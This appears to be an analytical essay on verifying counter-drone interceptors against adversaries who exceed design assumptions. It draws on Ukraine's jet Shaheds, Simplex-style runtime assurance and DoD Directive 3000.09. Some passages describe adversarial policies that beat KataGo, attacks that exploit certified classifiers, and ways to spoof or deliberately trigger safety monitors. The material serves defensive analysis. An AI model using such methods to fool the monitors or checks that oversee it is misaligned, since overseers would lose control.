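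A planner can also map the limits numerically, a middle option between these simple conditions and a full simulation. *Optimal Ground-to-Air Interception with Time-Varying Acceleration Bounds* (2026) plots the region of target altitudes and flight angles in which an interceptor passes within 1 m of the target. This region shrinks as the target turns harder. Of the two guidance rules compared, one has a much larger region than the other against the same target, so better software can sometimes widen an envelope without new hardware.

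### When the enemy's systems are secret

An engineer who distrusts every estimate of a secret drone's performance could exclude from her envelope only what physics forbids. No law of physics keeps a small aircraft below 60 m/s, and a jet-powered one can fly several times faster. With an envelope that wide, the guarantee for the site would cover no starting positions, much as the interval that a controller could hold vanished once the disturbance became too strong.

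A defender can sometimes keep the guarantee meaningful under a very wide envelope by improving her own equipment. Suppose she wants to cover attackers at up to 250 m/s. Under the same simplified rules, an interceptor that flies at 300 m/s and launches after 20 s needs a detection range of 6.8 km. If it launches after 5 s, 3.1 km is enough. This defence would cover secret propeller drones and many jets without any knowledge of their design. It would cost far more than the original, and the true requirements would be higher because real aircraft need a lot of room to turn at these speeds.

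The argument for a narrower envelope is that most defenders cannot afford such equipment, and that a conditional guarantee still forces the enemy to acquire something better. But the enemy may already have done so in secret.

Which side is right depends on how far the failure limit exceeds the enemy's likely abilities and how quickly he could close the gap. A limit that he could exceed only with a new type of engine may stay credible for years. The site's limit of 54.5 m/s is much weaker, because he may need only a larger motor to exceed it. That margin might be enough for a short deployment with recent intelligence, but it is too small to support a claim about any drone the enemy might build over the interceptor's service life. As in the example of two vehicles closing in a line, a small error matters most when the opponents are nearly matched.

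### Promises about conduct and promises about outcomes

A guarantee about a weapon's conduct, such as a limit on the number of launches, can hold against opponents far outside the envelope for a guarantee about how the encounter ends.

In a small example by Meira-Góes and colleagues, a controller allows action a but never action b, and the safety property forbids b and allows a at most twice. No change in the environment can make b happen, because the controller always blocks it. Whether a happens more than twice depends on the environment, so the limit on a holds under only some deviations.

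A promise about a weapon's conduct is only as strong as the information it relies on.

| Promise about the interceptor | What it relies on | How an enemy could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The site launches at most one | The number loaded | He cannot, from outside |
| Its motor stops after a fixed time | A clock on board | Tampering with the clock |
| It never leaves a set area | Its estimate of its own position | False navigation signals |
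| It never strikes a crewed aircraft | Recognition of the target | False signals, or a disguise that confuses its sensors |

The simpler guarantees can support the others. If the motor stops after 260 s, an interceptor flying at 60 m/s can travel at most 15.6 km under power in still air, even if false signals mislead it about its position. The engineer has to add the distance it could drift or glide.

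Guarantees that depend on recognising a target are the hardest to keep and often matter most. An enemy can make his drone resemble a protected aircraft so that the interceptor holds back or, more dangerously, make a protected aircraft look like an attacker. The designer can avoid relying on recognition by allowing launches only into airspace closed to all other traffic. The guarantee then depends on the closure being effective, which her side can check more easily than it can check the enemy's electronics.

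Conduct guarantees can also weaken outcome guarantees. The interceptor needs 260 s of flight to catch a drone fleeing at 45 m/s, but 750 s to catch one fleeing at 54.5 m/s. If its motor stops after 260 s, a drone slightly faster than 45 m/s can stay out of reach until then and fly in unopposed, so the time limit leaves no speed margin. A shorter limit would be safer for people outside the site, but would leave the site open to attackers within the original envelope.

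### Guarantees that weaken in steps

An ordinary contract promises nothing once its assumption fails. A designer can instead prove a series of contracts in which both the assumptions and the guarantees become weaker:

A₁ ⊆ A₂ ⊆ A₃ and G₁ ⊆ G₂ ⊆ G₃.

For the site, with one attacker detected at 3,000 m and no limit on flight time, the series could look like this.

| Attacker's top speed | What the defender can still guarantee |
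|---|---|
| 45 m/s | The interceptor reaches him at least 1,200 m from the centre |
| 54.5 m/s | The interceptor reaches him before he enters the 1,000 m circle |
| 60 m/s | He never comes within 900 m of the centre |
| Any speed | The site launches at most one interceptor |

The third guarantee is useful if the buildings near the centre can withstand an explosion 900 m away. It does not ensure that the interceptor catches the attacker, because an equally fast attacker can flee indefinitely.

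Some formal languages grade how fully a system meets a requirement. Robust linear temporal logic, which Meira-Góes and colleagues mention, replaces true and false with five levels of satisfaction. If a system cannot ensure that a condition always holds, it may still ensure that the condition holds from some point on, or at least that it keeps recurring. These levels suit a drone that drifts off course and recovers, but they are of little use for a site that a single warhead can destroy.

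Weakening a guarantee does not always make it hold against more opponents. Meira-Góes and colleagues also modelled a voting machine and a corrupt official who tries to change a vote after the voter has left. One property forbade the official to select, vote for or confirm a candidate, while a weaker one forbade only the confirmation. The machine tolerated exactly the same deviations under both properties, because any lapse that let the official confirm a vote also let him select and vote for a candidate. They suggest requiring a password at the confirmation step, so that the weaker property could hold even when the official can do the other two.

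The site has the same problem. Shrinking the protected circle from 1,000 m to 900 m raises the tolerable attacker speed from 54.5 to 60 m/s, but shrinking it further, even to 10 m, does not raise it any more. All these guarantees fail once the attacker is faster than the interceptor. To protect the centre against faster drones, the defender needs a second layer that does not have to outrun them, such as a shelter that can survive a hit.

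## Opponents who operate just outside the verified envelope

An attacker flying at 55 m/s, just above the site's limit of 54.5 m/s, crosses the 1,000 m circle 0.3 s before the interceptor can get there. Weather exceeds such limits by chance, but an enemy has a reason to exceed them, and that reason grows stronger as the defence stops more drones inside the envelope.

Records of past attacks are therefore a poor guide to future ones. Suppose an enemy has 1,000 drones, 50 of which can exceed 54.5 m/s, and has so far chosen among them at random. About 95% of past attackers then flew within the limit, so an engineer might expect a new interceptor to stop 95% of future ones. But the records date from before the interceptor, when slow drones got through as often as fast ones. Once it is in service, the enemy can send the 50 fast drones to this site and the slow ones elsewhere, and the interceptor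 may stop none of those 50.

An opponent who builds more of whatever got through last time will move his fleet outside the verified envelope, even if he doesn't understand the defence.

### A game in which the verifier moves first

A simple game captures the problem:

1. The verifier fixes the envelope, and the defence works up to some limit.
2. The opponent decides whether to exceed the limit, which costs him an extra amount c.
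3. If he exceeds it, he gains B, the value to him of a successful attack. If he doesn't, the defence stops him and he gains nothing.

He exceeds the limit whenever B > c. If the envelope has n limits, he needs to break only the cheapest one, so the condition becomes

B > min(c₁, …, cₙ).

Suppose a drone attacking the site costs $20,000, including a $2,000 motor whose price rises in proportion to its power. Exceeding 54.5 m/s takes 78% more power, which adds about $1,560 to the motor's price. If hitting the site is worth $1 million to the enemy, the extra cost will not deter him.

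The other cheap way to step outside the verified envelope is to add a second drone, for $20,000. If the first collision destroys the interceptor, nothing stops the second attacker. Even if the interceptor survived, a second attacker flying straight in from the opposite side would be only 171 m from the centre when the interceptor met it.

A faster interceptor helps the defender only up to a point. Once the defence can stop drones flying at up to about 100 m/s, a motor powerful enough to beat it costs the attacker more than a second drone. Making the interceptor even faster does not change the attacker's cheapest option, which is to add a second drone, so the defender should spend the money on a second interceptor instead.

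In the game, the opponent knows the limits and what it takes to exceed them. A real enemy may misjudge both, but he can learn from each attack.

### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The most thorough experiments on opponents who search for a system's weak spots come from the board game Go. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and is much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This second program could test how KataGo's neural network responded to any position, but had no access to the network's weights.

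Wang and colleagues' first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. It was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against a version that did not search ahead. When the researchers added a rule that blocked the trick, the attacker lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against the protected version, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and captured the ring. This attacker won 97.3% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it lost to human amateurs.

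From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions in which this attack was under way. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against an updated KataGo. After more training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even though KataGo was searching much further ahead.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against newly trained attackers. More search steps per move make KataGo stronger.

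| Defence | KataGo's search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| The same, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | 512 | 81% |
| A different type of neural network, the transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the computing power that went into the defender, but it won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 steps. The defences therefore made attacks harder without ruling them out. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power.

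The attackers made only legal moves, so a proof covering every legal opponent would have applied to them. KataGo had no such proof, and it trained mostly against opponents that played like itself. The experiments therefore don't show a proof failing, but they are strong evidence that good average performance does not protect a system from an opponent who looks for its weaknesses.

Later work has reduced the weakness. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined transformers with the older type of network and cut the attack's estimated probability of success from 70% to 24%. They measured this on 24 recorded games, not against an attacker trained to beat the new network. The KataGo project switched its main training run to transformers in August 2026 because they are stronger and more efficient. Tseng and colleagues' result suggests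 this switch alone will not remove the weakness.

In experiments on a different two-player task, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training against a varied population of opponents also made programs harder to exploit. However, a newly trained attacker still learned to beat each of these programs more than half the time.

### Attacks outside a certified distance

Some image classifiers label an image and also issue a certificate with a radius r, which mathematically guarantees that every image within distance r of the original gets the same label. One common measure of distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

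An attacker can make a change that is large by this measure but that a person would barely notice. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Darkening the image by lowering each value by 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves it a distance of 0.02 × √3,072, or about 1.1. A typical certified radius for such images is about 0.5, so the certificate doesn't cover this change.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, searched for smooth changes of this kind that would make a classifier mislabel an image and certify the wrong label. The certificate is still true, because all images close to the altered one get the same wrong label. But a user who takes a large certified radius as a sign that the label is correct will be misled.

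Altered versions of small images received larger average radii than the originals at all four settings tested (0.65 compared with 0.47 at one of them). Altered versions of larger photographs did so at only one of three settings, and by a small margin. Another certification method, applied to a group of small networks, certified wrong labels for 33% of altered images and correct labels for only 28% of ordinary images.

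*Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses certificates. A certificate guarantees that no change to the input below a certain size will succeed, so the attacker can skip those and try larger ones. This attack found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its typical change was more than 10% smaller.

These guarantees limit the distance between images because mathematicians can prove theorems about that distance, not because an opponent would struggle to exceed the limit. An engineer who certifies an interceptor's camera this way would still have to show that an enemy cannot change a drone's appearance by more than the certified distance.

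### Jet-powered drones over Ukraine

Russia has attacked Ukraine for years with Shaheds, Iranian-designed drones that originally had propellers. The first ones flew at about 185 km/h, or 51 m/s (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia’s first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h*). Ukraine learned to shoot them down with cheap interceptor drones. The fastest interceptors typically reach 300 to 400 km/h, or 83 to 111 m/s (Hürriyet Daily News, *Jet-powered drones outpace Ukrainian defenses*), so they were much faster than the first Shaheds.

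Russia then fitted jet engines to its Shahed drones. Culverwell (2026) reports in *Ukraine tests interceptors to down Russian jet-powered Shaheds* that the new drones can fly at up to 600 km/h (167 m/s). An adviser to Ukraine's president counted 1,500 launches in July 2026 and 2,500 in August by the time of the report. At that speed, a drone would reach the site's 1,000 m circle 12 s after detection, 8 s before the interceptor launched.

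Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, presents the faster drones as Russia's response to Ukraine's success. She argues that they threaten the cheap layer that keeps Ukraine's missile defences affordable, but do not defeat the missile defences themselves. Altman (2026), in *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving*, reports that the Geran-4 model uses altitude as well as speed to evade low-cost interceptors.

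*Russia is building jet drones that fly 800 kilometers per hour* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Ukraine was still shooting down about 55% of the jet drones with a mix of aircraft, gun turrets and interceptors. Ukraine also uses electronic warfare to steer drones into narrow corridors, where interceptors are more likely to hit them. The 55% figure combines all these methods, so it doesn't measure how well the interceptors perform alone.

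### Wider margins and gradual failure

Designers usually respond by adding a margin beyond the expected limit. Ukraine's fastest interceptors were typically 1.6 to 2.2 times as fast as the first Shaheds, a much larger margin than the 21% at the site, but Russia overcame it with a single change of engine. A margin should therefore extend to the point where the enemy's next step would be expensive or slow. Even the need for a new type of engine may not be enough of an obstacle, since Russia could afford to launch thousands of jet drones.

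Another response is to design the system so that small violations do only small harm. Control engineers call one version of this input-to-state stability. The error x must satisfy

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(D),

where D is the largest disturbance so far. The term β fades to zero over time, while γ is zero without a disturbance and grows with D.

The one-variable controller with the rule u = −0.7x has this property for disturbances up to about 0.71. In that range, the error is at most 2D after the initial error fades, so raising D from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the error bound from 1 to 1.2. The bound fails for larger disturbances because the control cannot exceed 1, and a constant disturbance of 0.75 makes the error grow without limit.

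For software that makes decisions in steps, the corresponding property limits the number of errors. If the surroundings break an assumption n times, the system breaks its guarantee at most kn times, for some fixed k. Robust rules for the drone guarding two gates would have k = 1. This limit works well for occasional accidents, but an enemy who attacks both gates 100 times could still get 100 intruders through.

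When a defence fails gradually, an attacker gains nothing by exceeding a limit only slightly. At the site, an attacker flying straight in at 55 m/s gets 9 m inside the circle before the interceptor meets him. If the buildings can withstand an explosion 900 m away, he has to exceed 60 m/s to do serious harm. That raises the cost of the larger motor from about $1,560 to about $2,740, still far less than the $1 million the attack is worth to him.

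### Keeping the envelope secret

An enemy who doesn't know the limit may overspend. If he knows only that the defence fails somewhere between 50 and 90 m/s, he has to build for 90 m/s to be sure of getting through, and the larger motor costs about $14,000. The attacks on certified classifiers also suggest that publishing exact limits helps an attacker. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) proves that, in a simplified game, misleading the attacker helps the defender.

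The defender reveals the system's limits whenever she uses it. If speed alone decides the outcome, each attack at a well-chosen speed halves the enemy's uncertainty, and six attacks narrow a range of 40 m/s to less than 1 m/s. The enemy can also study similar systems. Wang and colleagues trained a program only against KataGo, a Go program, and it won 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other superhuman programs it had never played. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the program's strategy from its games and won more than 90% of his games against an unrelated KataGo bot. According to Tseng and colleagues, the attack also works against two closed-source programs, so keeping their code secret did not protect them.

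Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Researchers could attack KataGo because it was open source, and its developer began training it against the weakness after they published the attack. Players had used the program for years without exploiting the flaw, so openness helps most when someone is trying to break the system. A manufacturer's assurance is a weak substitute for outside checks. Mukhina (2026), in *Combat shows speed alone can’t catch Russia’s jet-powered drones*, reports that eight Ukrainian firms had said their interceptors were ready for the jet drones, but they were not ready in combat.

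A defender can hide the exact figures from the enemy while showing them to independent reviewers. She should calculate the guarantee as if the enemy knew everything, so a leak cannot invalidate it.

### Revising the envelope

If the enemy finds a new way to operate outside the verified envelope every A months and the defender needs R months to respond, the site is exposed for a fraction R/A of the time, up to 100%. With R = 6, it is exposed a quarter of the time if A = 24, and always if A is 6 or less.

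The defender can reduce R by preparing for departures before they happen. In the nine-round Go experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender against them. A defender who waits for an enemy to reveal a weakness avoids that search, but only after an attack has succeeded.

Physical defences take longer to change than software. AI can help an engineer update her proofs within days, but factories have to build new interceptors. Ukraine had tested four interceptors against jet drones by the end of August 2026, and Katola (2026), in *Ukraine’s new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reported the first successes of a new model in September. Manufacturers said that building enough interceptors and training their pilots could take up to six months. By November, Mukhina was reporting that Russia's newest jet drone might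 reach 1,000 km/h.

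## Detecting a broken assumption and switching to a verified fallback

A factory needs months to build a better interceptor, but an attacker who breaks an assumption may be seconds from his target. The defending system has to notice the violation during the encounter and switch to a controller whose guarantee still holds. Engineers call this runtime assurance, and its usual form is the Simplex architecture. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe its main parts:

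- The primary controller normally flies the vehicle. It may be a neural network, a complicated program or a human pilot, and the safety proof does not depend on it.
- The monitor checks the vehicle's state and the primary controller's commands for signs of danger.
- The fallback controller has one job, which is to keep the vehicle safe.
- The switching rule determines which controller's commands reach the vehicle.

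The engineer can replace the neural network without repeating the proof, because the proof covers only the other three parts.

The switch has to happen before a failure becomes unavoidable. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not crashed yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. The monitor therefore predicts the state after the next command and checks whether the fallback could keep the vehicle safe from there. If it could, the monitor lets the command through; otherwise, the fallback takes over.

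An engineer can compute these safe states in advance if the system is small. Otherwise, the monitor simulates the fallback during flight and checks that it would bring the vehicle to a state known to be safe, such as hovering or circling in clear air. Even the fallback can then be unverified software, because if it fails to find a new safe path, the vehicle follows the last one that passed the check. Other designs use barrier functions to adjust the primary controller's commands gradually instead of switching.

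ASTM F3269, a standard for runtime assurance in uncrewed aircraft, grew out of the Simplex architecture. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as a route to certification for aircraft whose primary controllers cannot be verified in the usual way. It allows several fallbacks side by side, such as one for avoiding other aircraft, one for avoiding the ground and one for staying out of no-fly zones. These can conflict when an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. A system that handles the most urgent danger first may cross the boundary to avoid the ground, which may be right for a survey drone but wrong for an armed drone with a town on the other side.

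### Three conditions for a proof

Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, proved the safety of the architecture in PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Their theorem has three conditions:

1. The system starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's test is satisfied or the fallback can take over.
2. While the primary controller is in charge, the system stays safe between one check and the next. Whenever the monitor's test fails, the system is in a state from which the fallback can take over.
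3. From every such state, the fallback keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

The second condition requires the monitor to detect the danger and the switch to the fallback to happen in time. This must hold for everything the primary controller might do within the vehicle's physical limits, so the theorem also applies when that controller is a neural network.

One example from Slagel and colleagues is a drone that follows another. Suppose both fly at between 10 and 30 m/s, the follower must stay 20 m behind, and its fallback brakes at 5 m/s² until it reaches 10 m/s. If the monitor checks the distance every 0.5 s, the follower could come 10 m closer between checks and another 40 m while braking, so the monitor has to switch to the fallback at 70 m. While working on the proof, the team found that it also needed a limit on the time between checks, which would be 4 s with these numbers.

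The fallback in this example depends on an assumption about the other drone. The follower never brakes below 10 m/s, so if the leader stops and hovers, the follower will eventually hit it, no matter how early it switches to the fallback.

Detecting a violation can take longer than reacting to it. The site's more realistic sensor measures an attacker's position every 0.5 s with an error of up to 10 m. Two such errors can change the apparent distance travelled by 20 m, so a speed calculated over T seconds can be wrong by 20/T m/s, or 40 m/s over a single 0.5 s interval. The monitor has to measure for at least 4 s to guarantee an alarm at 55 m/s and no false alarm at 45 m/s. An attacker moving at 55 m/s covers 220 m in that time.

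### An alarm that comes too late

In the example of two vehicles closing in a line, suppose the fallback relies on the same assumption as the primary controller, that the opponent's acceleration is at most B = 20 m/s². With braking of 30 m/s², our vehicle then needs 500 m to cancel a closing speed of 100 m/s, so the engineer sets the monitor to switch to the fallback at that distance.

If the opponent can actually accelerate at 25 m/s², our vehicle needs 1,000 m. Braking from 500 m reduces the closing speed by only 5 m/s every second, and the vehicles collide after 5.9 s, still closing at 71 m/s. Even a perfect measurement of the opponent's acceleration would not help, because the fallback is already braking as hard as it can. The opponent can also wait until the gap is 500 m before accelerating, so the monitor has no earlier violation to detect.

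Delays increase the required distance. Under the table's assumptions, the opponent accelerates at full strength during the delay and our vehicle does not brake until the delay ends.

| Delay before braking | Switching distance for B = 20 | Switching distance for B = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 m | 1,000 m |
| 0.1 s | 530 m | 1,061 m |
| 0.5 s | 658 m | 1,319 m |

The fallback takes over when the primary controller's assumption has failed, so a proof of the fallback that uses the same assumption guarantees nothing at that point. The engineer therefore has to verify the fallback for a wider envelope than the primary controller. The drawback of the wider envelope is that a monitor set for B = 25 interrupts the primary controller at 1,000 m even when the opponent is weak.

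The designer can partly avoid this drawback by having the fallback guarantee only conduct by the weapon that does not depend on the attacker's speed, such as staying inside a set area.

### Aircraft that pull up by themselves

The best-known runtime assurance system in military service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning his F-16 at nearly 9 g over Arizona. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 s while his instructor radioed him to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

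The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system has only one recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull. The system starts it when the predicted recovery path, with a safety buffer, would touch the terrain. The designers ranked their requirements as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and, last, "prevent collisions". Ranking non-interference above collision prevention makes sense because a pilot who finds the system a nuisance can turn it off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots do so.

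To find out how late the system could act, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From these tests they set a limit of 1.5 s. A recovery that starts less than 1.5 s before the last possible moment is not considered a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

The Air Force Research Laboratory credited Auto GCAS with saving 13 lives and 12 aircraft, according to *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023). *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, gives the same totals. The potential benefit is large, because flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths (Weber, 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*).

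This is strong evidence that a monitor and a simple fallback can work in service. But the ground is stationary, and the aircraft carries a map of it. Avoiding an enemy is harder because the system has to predict the movement of something that can change course after the recovery begins.

### A weaker guarantee after the model fails

Most runtime assurance proofs don't cover what happens when the model itself is wrong. In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) designed a safety controller that still offers some assurance in that case. They tested it with an early version of ACAS X, the US Federal Aviation Administration's collision-avoidance system, which advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

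The safety controller has a library of seven plans, each made up of one or two pieces of advice. An example is "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then at 2,500 or more". For each plan, it calculates the smallest vertical separation that could occur when the aircraft pass, allowing for a pilot who takes 5 s to respond. It then applies three rules:

- If there is still time to switch to a safe plan later, it does not interfere.
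- If time is running out, it chooses a plan that guarantees at least 100 feet of separation.
- If no plan guarantees 100 feet, it chooses the one with the largest guaranteed separation, which might be 60 feet.

The team proved in Coq, another proof-checking program, that the calculated separation is correct within the model.

They then simulated encounters chosen because ACAS X handled them badly. With ACAS X alone, about 90% ended in a near-collision. When the sensors behaved as the model assumed, the safety controller prevented every near-collision. The team also tested realistic sensor noise that the model did not include, which could make the measured horizontal distance jump from 50 to 800 feet. With this noise, about 45% of encounters ended in a near-collision when ACAS X and the safety controller ran together, and fewer did when the safety controller ran alone. Across 500,000 encounters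 typical of American airspace, adding the safety controller to ACAS X reduced near-collisions by only 3.6%, probably because such difficult encounters are rare there.

Halving the failures after an assumption has broken is useful, but the weaker guarantee still assumes that the model is correct from that moment on. If the measured position is wrong, the guaranteed 60 feet may be wrong too. The model also assumes that both aircraft keep flying straight in the horizontal plane, which an enemy that has already broken one assumption is unlikely to do.

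### Safety trips on the X-62A

In 2023 and 2024, AI programs flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in close-range mock combat against an F-16 with a human pilot (Bailey, 2026, *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-Controlled Fighter Intercept*). Nobody had proved that these programs were safe. The aircraft relied on a system of "safety trips" that dates from the late 1990s.

The Air Current reports that the trips monitor over 200 limits. Castrejon describes these limits as a sandbox, smaller than what the aircraft can really do. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot on board. Bill Gray, the test school's chief test pilot, said every flight test had therefore been "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

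The trips were designed to protect the aircraft and its crew from bad commands by the AI, not to stop the AI from losing the fight, and the opponent was a cooperating test aircraft. The flights are good evidence that a monitor can contain an unverified controller, but they don't test the monitor against an enemy who tries to exploit the trip limits. The fallback was also a trained human, who can improvise in ways that nobody has to anticipate in a proof, whereas an interceptor drone has nobody on board to take over.

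Later tests gave the AI a larger role. Defense One (2026) reports that in late 2025 the X-62A evaded a simulated missile without any action by the pilot. Bailey's account of the 2026 intercepts mentions a companion programme that tested "enhanced autonomy safety rules" on the aircraft.

### Updating the safe set during a flight

When a vehicle discovers that a limit was wrong, it can compute a new safe set instead of switching to a fixed fallback. Computing it from scratch may take hours. A warm start saves time by beginning with the old value function, which is often close to the new one.

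*Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) proves that a warm start never overstates safety once the calculation has converged, whatever function it starts from. The result is exact if no starting value is lower than the correct one. This holds when an opponent turns out to be stronger than the engineer assumed, because the old values are then too optimistic. The vehicle cannot rely on a half-finished update, however, because the values stay too optimistic until the calculation converges. In the paper's examples, warm starts were 1.6 times faster than the standard method.

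In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) later combined warm starts with two other techniques for a quadcopter that measures the wind as it flies. They split its ten-variable model into parts with four, four and two state variables, and solved each part on a coarse grid, then on a finer one.

| Method | Time to update the safe set |
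|---|---|
| Splitting the model | 3.1 hours |
| Splitting and a warm start | 22 minutes |
| Splitting, a warm start and a coarse grid first | 2 minutes |

In a full flight simulation, an update took 206.6 s on average. A drone can wait that long if it has a calm area to retreat to, but the site's interceptor cannot, because an attacker needs only 44 s to reach the circle.

Another option is to compute the safe sets before the flight. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) treats an uncertain limit as an extra state variable and trains a DeepReach network on its whole range. During the flight, the vehicle only looks up the safe set for the current limit. Training took an hour and a quarter for a pursuit game with three ordinary variables and one uncertain limit.

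In one simulation of this game, an engine failure halves the evader's maximum turn rate from 5 to 2.5 radians per second. An evader that keeps using the old safe set continues towards its goal, reacts too late and collides with the pursuer. An evader that looks up the new set starts to escape immediately and narrowly survives. However, the failure has already put it in a state with no guaranteed escape, and it survives because the engine recovers in time. A vehicle can also measure its own turn rate, the limit that changed here, whereas a defender can observe an enemy's ability only to the extent that the enemy has chosen to use it.

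Faster calculations have removed much of the computing delay for small problems. *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs* (Llanes, Abate and Coogan, 2022) computes only where the vehicles could go under the fallback, which takes less than 5 ms for eight variables. The method updated the controls of two quadcopters 100 times a second and kept them apart when an unsafe controller sent both to the same point. The test included no opponent, since both quadcopters obeyed the safety system. Weekly and Bayen's solver recomputes a complete safe set on board, but only for small problems. With such tools, the vehicle may take much longer to learn the enemy's new limit than to compute the safe set for it.

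### Deceived monitors

A monitor is only as reliable as its sensors. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. If an enemy could feed it a false position, it might compare the flight path with the wrong terrain. It could then fail to pull up before a mountain, or pull up over flat ground and lead the pilot to turn it off.

Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that incoming data are within a reasonable range. This catches a broken sensor that reports an impossible position, but a spoofer can shift the apparent position slowly enough for every reading to look plausible. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if a system that supports it has failed. The rule is sensible because a faulty navigation unit could otherwise make the aircraft roll upside down and pull into the ground, but an enemy who can cause such a failure may be able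 to disable this protection.

The monitor benefits from sensors that the primary controller does not use and the enemy cannot easily reach, such as an on-board clock. Extra equipment has its own risks, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance can increase the "attack surface", the number of places where an intruder might get into the system.

### No safe place to stop

Civil fallbacks usually end in a state that the vehicle can hold indefinitely. A car stops, a quadcopter hovers, an aeroplane circles and a spacecraft enters a safe orbit. In combat, these states can be dangerous because they make the vehicle's position easy to predict, so a drone that hovers to avoid a collision becomes an easy target.

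If the site's interceptor lands whenever an assumption fails, the conduct guarantee still holds but the outcome guarantee is lost. When no fallback can guarantee the outcome, the best option may be for the interceptor to keep chasing the attacker while the site switches to another layer of defence.

### Enemies who provoke the fallback

An enemy who knows the switching rule can trigger it on purpose. Suppose the interceptor returns to base whenever it measures an attacker above 54.5 m/s. If a drone that normally flies at 45 m/s briefly exceeds this limit in a dive and then levels out, the interceptor turns back and the drone continues towards the site. If the dive gained the drone 50 m, an interceptor that ignored the alarm could still have met it about 1,170 m from the centre, outside the circle.

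A false missile warning could work in a similar way against an aircraft that evades missiles automatically. Each warning would make the aircraft manoeuvre and might force it to give up an attack, without the enemy firing anything.

Hobbs and colleagues treat false alarms as errors and advise designers to study what rate is acceptable. A rate measured in ordinary flying is a poor guide to how often alarms will occur when an enemy can cause them at will. The harm each alarm does to the defender matters more. In a latched system, the fallback stays in control until a separate condition is met, such as a reset by an operator, so one alarm may take the vehicle out of the whole fight. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the danger has passed, but an enemy can trigger it repeatedly. If the site's interceptor loses more than about 8 s, an attacker flying straight in at 45 m/s reaches the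 circle first, so four pauses of just over 2 s would be enough.

The designer can reduce this risk by letting the interceptor continue its pursuit when only an assumption about the attacker has failed. The interceptor is no longer guaranteed to catch an attacker that flies faster than assumed, but it may still do so if it keeps pursuing. The designer can reserve fallbacks that withdraw the interceptor for breaches of limits on its own behavior, preferably limits that an enemy cannot affect from outside.

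Some fallbacks have to stay even though an enemy might provoke them. The law can require an attack to stop when the target turns out to be protected, so an interceptor that identifies its target as a crewed civilian aircraft has to break off, even though the target may be an enemy imitation. A second, independent sensor would make the imitation harder, and a second interceptor would let the site keep defending itself while the first one withdraws.

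## Who certifies the assumptions: weapons approval and legal review

Before the site's interceptor enters service, somebody has to accept the assumption that attackers fly at 45 m/s or less. The engineer can prove what follows from that limit, but she has no authority to decide that it is good enough for a weapon. In the United States, several officials share that decision. The main rules they follow are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, whose latest public version came out in January 2023.

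### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons required testing and training that "will ensure" that the weapons work as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries". The 2023 version requires the same measures to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapons work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

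The new wording lowers the standard of proof and narrows the range of countermeasures a weapon must withstand. Read literally, the 2012 text required success against any adversary who adapts, with no limit on the adversary's equipment, and no interceptor could achieve that. The 2023 text makes the limit explicit, which is more honest. But the directive does not define "realistic" or "practicable", so somebody has to decide for each weapon which countermeasures qualify. In early 2023 an official might reasonably have excluded jet engines on cheap attack drones, but by the summer of 2026 Russia was launching jet-powered drones by the thousand.

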